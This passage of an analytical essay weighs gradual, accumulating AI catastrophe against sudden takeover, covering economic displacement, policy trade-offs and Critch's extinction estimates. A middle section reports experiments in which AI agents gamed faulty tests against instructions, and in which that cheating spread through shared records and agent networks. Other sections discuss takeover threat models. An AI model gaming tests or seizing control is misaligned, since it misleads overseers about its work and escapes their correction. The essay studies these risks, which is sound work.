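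They also disagreed about how much growth a company would lose by looking after people. To adapt an example of Christiano's, suppose that most companies reinvest 99% of their profits, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. If growth rates are proportional to reinvestment, the generous company will have grown nearly 7,000-fold by the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, so it will have lost ground but still be enormous. Critch thought that ruthless companies could gain a bigger advantage early on, through changes too subtle to alarm governments. Another commenter expected a few powerful governments to force a slowdown if their own AI advisers honestly warned them of extinction.

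Christiano's objection is strongest against the end of the story, because a company that paid any attention to its shareholders wouldn't let the oxygen they breathe run out. It is weaker against the loss of control, because boards could give up their checks one at a time for sensible business reasons. It also offers little comfort to people without shares, since a company could serve its owners perfectly and leave everyone else without an income.

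Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and states rely on their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to listen to voters. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. AI systems might also outbid people for land and energy, leaving them not only powerless but unable to afford necessities. All of this could happen without any AI system planning it. The argument also suggests why the loss of power might be permanent, which Kasirzadeh's point about interconnection doesn't. Past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they depended on people, but a state run by AI might not depend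 on them.

In Kasirzadeh's account, people would face years of visible harm before a trigger caused the collapse. More blackouts, frauds and cyberattacks might show them that resilience was falling. The decline Critch describes needs no trigger and can happen while prosperity rises, so the usual economic statistics could look excellent even as people lost control.

### Are AI's harms compounding now?

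There is good experimental evidence that bad behaviour can spread between AI systems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code designed to pass the test. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a shared record showing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

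An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated. The results also varied by model. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested was more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. This is a small-scale example of the contest between damage and repair. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not accumulate from one task to the next.

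It lasted longer in some other conditions. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results don't show how often such behaviour starts or spreads in ordinary work.

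Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that Google DeepMind saw something similar in a test with 100 agents and 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to fool the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. In the end 14% of the agents cheated, but about a quarter reported the cheating.

Evidence from computer security is harder to interpret. By mid-November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 newly recorded software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's view that researchers found most of them with the help of AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the share attackers use has stayed at about 1.4%. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* also gives 1.4% for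 the first half of the year, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

If the share of flaws used in attacks stays at 1.4%, an increase from 50,000 flaws to 100,000 raises the number used in attacks from 700 to 1,400. Estimates of the actual increase vary widely. The Next Web reports that VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws rose 10% from one half-year to the next, while the number of published flaws rose 45%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Google figure of almost 100% growth in exploitation. The companies may be counting different things over different periods.

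Finding more flaws can make software safer if developers fix them before anyone attacks. The doubling could therefore reflect faster repair as well as greater danger. A count of flaws doesn't measure whether attacks leave hospitals, banks or governments weaker even after repairs, as they would have to in a slide towards collapse.

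## Whether the two accounts conflict

Both accounts could be true. They sound like rivals because writers who describe the slower routes to catastrophe often complain that other researchers have neglected those routes. A policy against one kind of catastrophe might also help with the other, do nothing about it or make it worse.

### Did earlier researchers neglect the slow routes?

Kasirzadeh says that discussion of AI's existential risks "often neglects" catastrophes that build up in small steps. She also makes the narrower claim that philosophers haven't properly defended the accumulative hypothesis. She acknowledges exceptions, including a 2022 paper in which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat current and near-term AI as a possible existential risk factor.

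In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) writes that effective altruists no longer neglect the danger of losing control of an early AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as people across all kinds of tasks). In his view, they still neglect what happens to human industries if we survive that stage. By about 2016, while doing research at MIRI, he had concluded that dangers involving many AI systems are harder to turn into concrete research problems than those involving one, and so would get less attention.

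Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks already had a category for slow failures. It sorted the risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value, for example because evolutionary competition wears its values away. This resembles Critch's later economic story but is nothing like Kasirzadeh's collapse. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out that failures in some of Bostrom's later categories could also happen slowly. It also quotes Christiano's description of a world that goes off the rails without "any discrete point" at which people agree that it has.

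By 2021 specialists were far from agreed on the takeover story. In a survey that year, 75 of the 135 researchers invited were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". About 69% had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario, the takeover story that most people remember from Bostrom's book, since they entered the field, though they may just have come to think other scenarios more likely. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

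These figures predate ChatGPT, and they measure what researchers believed, not what they worked on. The survey's organisers said most discussion was still about powerful, misaligned systems taking control. So the complaint seems fair about how researchers divided their effort, but they did know about the slower routes.

A related worry is that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that such talk doesn't distract the public, but the experiments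 didn't test how it affects funders and legislators, who have limited budgets and time.

### What "decisive" means

Kasirzadeh supports her description of the usual view with a remark by Ord, who she says takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". In the same remark, a true existential catastrophe is "the point where we failed". The quotation is hard to trace because Kasirzadeh cites page 20 of a chapter that her own reference list places on pages 106 to 111. Page 20 of the British edition of Ord's *The Precipice* is about how long humanity might survive and doesn't contain the remark.

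Convergence Analysis quotes other passages in *The Precipice* that suggest Ord's decisive event needn't be quick. Ord worries that people this century could lock in a climate disaster that happens much later. He would date the existential catastrophe to when the disaster is locked in, because that is when humanity loses its potential. His estimates of the risk over the next hundred years also count a slow disaster if its "point of no return" falls within the century.

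People might not notice this point. If humanity irrevocably gave up new technology, Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe, provided our potential greatly exceeds what we have now. He compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child may not suffer at all at the time.

On this reading, Kasirzadeh's hypothesis includes a decisive event, because the slow decline she describes ends with a trigger that makes collapse unrecoverable. A loss of control with no threshold is a harder case for Ord. If each of many small concessions makes recovery slightly less likely, there may be no single point at which humanity failed. Greaves's definition in terms of expected value doesn't remove this difficulty, since each concession might lower the expected value of the future only a little.

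Vredenburgh uses "decisive" in yet another sense, for a risk that comes from an agent, or a group acting together, with centralised control over the means of destruction. Her example is nuclear war. Her example of an accumulating risk, which she calls "aggregative", is a financial crisis, in which many connected banks become fragile without anyone planning it. A banking system can fail within days, so speed doesn't distinguish her two examples.

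Kasirzadeh, however, compares *accumulating* risk to the steady build-up of nuclear weapons. Both comparisons are reasonable, because a nuclear war would be sudden but would depend on earlier decisions. The main events of the Cuban Missile Crisis took a week, but by then, as Ord recounts, the Soviet Union had delivered 158 nuclear warheads to Cuba. More than 90 of them were tactical weapons meant for use against an American invasion, and Khrushchev had given the local commander the codes and the authority to fire them. He later ordered his forces not to use them without his permission, but he feared they would disobey.

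### How one route could lead to the other

Earlier damage to society could make a sudden AI catastrophe possible. An AI system that needs human allies would find them more easily in a bitterly divided country. A government that can't tell real evidence from deepfakes would respond more slowly to a warning. If companies have already stopped checking what their automated managers do, fewer people would be able to notice a plot. A failed takeover could also bring down an already weakened society.

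Each route could also prevent the other. Superintelligence probably requires advanced chips, huge amounts of electricity and a working world economy, so a collapse in 2035 might prevent a takeover in 2040. Even without a collapse, years of AI-driven fraud and blackouts might lead governments to restrict AI before anyone builds a system capable of taking over. Conversely, an early takeover that killed everyone would prevent the economy from displacing people.

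Solving the takeover problem could even speed up economic displacement. If engineers made AI systems reliably obedient, companies would have less reason to keep human managers. Critch says that research on obedience doesn't address this danger, because some of the people giving the orders may not care whether humanity survives. He calls their attitude *successionism*, the acceptance of AI as a species that will replace us within our lifetimes. Some hold it out of ideology, and others put their own goals first, which Critch compares to tobacco companies profiting from products that harm people.

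This gives Critch an answer to Christiano's objection that the economic story depends on AI systems disobeying their owners. The story could also play out with an obedient system if its owner were a successionist. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to go along with the dehumanisation of the economy and gain power as they do. He estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already accept human extinction for the sake of other goals.

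The estimate about developers comes from his conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who are not a representative sample. One commenter on the essay replied that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On this view, the difficulty is getting them to agree that extinction is coming and on which policies would prevent it. If displacement takes years, AI systems could help them work this out.

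### What Critch's probabilities imply

Critch puts the chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out as a result at 35%. He gives a *further* 50% to extinction through gradual displacement, for a total of 85%. He expects most of the first danger before 2030, when he thinks events could make extinction inevitable, with everyone dead by 2040. Most of the second falls between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. He puts 40 of the 50 percentage points in that decade. (When he quoted the passage in a later discussion, the figure was 44, which looks like a slip because he describes it as 80% of the 50.)

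Displacement can only kill people who survive the first danger. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving it, so the further 50% chance of extinction from displacement amounts to a 77% chance given survival (50 ÷ 65). The chance of surviving both dangers is 0.65 × 0.23, or about 15%.

| Change to Critch's estimates | Early loss of control | Displacement, given survival so far | Total risk of extinction |
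|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 77% | 85% |
| Halve the risk of losing control | 17.5% | 77% | 81% |
| Halve the risk of displacement | 35% | 38.5% | 60% |
| Halve both | 17.5% | 38.5% | 49% |

Halving the risk of early loss of control raises humanity's overall chance of survival by only 4 percentage points. It prevents loss of control in another 17.5% of cases, but displacement then causes extinction in 77% of those. Halving the later risk of extinction from displacement raises the overall chance of survival by 25 points.

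This result depends on Critch's pessimism about displacement. Someone who agreed with him about the first danger but thought the second only 5% likely, given survival, would put the total at 38%. Halving the first risk would then reduce the total to 22%, while halving the second would reduce it only to 37%. Before using these sums to set priorities, we'd need to know whether 77% is roughly right and how hard each risk is to halve.

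Another commenter doubted that the slow route would have time to finish. Technology advanced enough to run an economy without people would probably also make it easy to kill everyone, deliberately or by accident. If so, a quicker catastrophe would happen first, even if the control problem were nominally solved. Critch agreed that extinction within ten years would most likely come from a loss of control, but his displacement scenario can last until 2050.

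That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a longer wait also leaves more time for a sudden disaster. But the objection may be partly about classification. The causes of death that Critch includes in the displacement scenario are armed conflict as well as pollution and resource depletion. A war that killed everyone in a week, after people had spent fifteen years handing the economy to AI, could therefore count toward his 50%.

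### Would the policies work together?

Kasirzadeh recommends a different kind of oversight for each hypothesis and calls the two kinds complementary. She proposes centralised controls to guard against a takeover, modelled on those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulating harms, she wants many bodies to monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

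Neither account can replace the other. Vredenburgh makes this point about one of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's survival stories, a "technical plateau" in which AI stops improving before it becomes powerful enough to destroy us. A plateau would protect people against a future superintelligence, but existing systems could still spread through banks, armies and governments and make them more fragile.

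The two dangers may also differ in the warning people get. Cappelen and his co-authors think a serious accident could persuade the public to support a ban on dangerous AI, as accidents at nuclear power stations turned people against nuclear energy. Vredenburgh finds this plausible for decisive risks but less so for some accumulating ones, because a connected system can absorb shocks until it is close to failure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks held less and less cash in reserve. When one ran short it could borrow from another, so its trouble didn't lead to stricter regulation. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI.

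A takeover risk can also build up through many small choices. The *precautionary principle* is, roughly, that we shouldn't choose a policy with a large enough chance of very serious harm. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 1% and each new AI model adds an independent 0.01% chance of extinction. No single model comes near the limit, but a thousand together carry a risk of about 9.5%. Vredenburgh says the principle doesn't specify whether to judge the models one at a time or together. She expects politicians to look at single decisions, since they have been similarly short-term in their thinking about climate change.

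Accidents are therefore the more promising route to a ban, but she raises a moral problem with relying on them. If a regulator kept safety rules loose in the hope that a disaster would change people's minds, it would use the victims as a means to help everyone else. A regulator with no such plan would have to count on an accident bad enough to prompt a ban without being an existential threat.

Work on the two accounts also competes for limited money and attention. Kasirzadeh wants safety researchers to take the study of compounding social harms as seriously as the study of superintelligence. Some work would serve both purposes, such as keeping hospitals running when their networks fail, but an expert who spends a year on stress tests can't spend it on detecting deceptive AI. Critch spends most of his time on a healthcare company and one to one and a half working days a week on the control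 problem, although he expects the danger from loss of control to come sooner. Healthcare serves humans rather than machines, and he hopes that strong industries of this kind will lobby for policies that keep people alive. Another commenter asked how such industries could keep their influence once machines had most of the economic and military power. Critch replied that people must keep some of that power to survive, and that as patients they still have some influence over healthcare.

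The two accounts conflict most sharply over central control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let a few states keep nuclear weapons and asked the rest not to acquire them. A similar arrangement for AI could leave the most capable systems with a few governments or companies, which is the concentration of power that Kulveit and colleagues fear. It might also require extensive surveillance. One participant in the discussion of Critch's essay argued that, as training becomes cheaper, a ban on dangerous AI research would have to cover ever smaller computers and eventually those in people's homes. Mass surveillance is one of the harms that weaken society in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario.

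How bad this conflict is depends on what the central body can do. An international inspectorate that could stop a training run but had no advanced AI of its own would be much less dangerous than a single government project that owned the best systems. Courts and rival governments could also limit what inspectors may look at. These limits might slow the inspectorate in an emergency, which matters if a takeover could happen in days.

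In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They doubt the sudden takeover story and would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI to a few trusted developers. They warn that trying to restrict it this way would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

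METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace of improvement doesn't refute those who expect slow adoption of AI, since they expect most of the delay to occur in hospitals, offices and factories. But it makes their position riskier, because a takeover could begin inside an AI company long before most organisations had adopted its products. Spare power stations and trusted public officials would help people survive a cyberattack, but they would be much less use against a system that could defeat every attempt to stop it.
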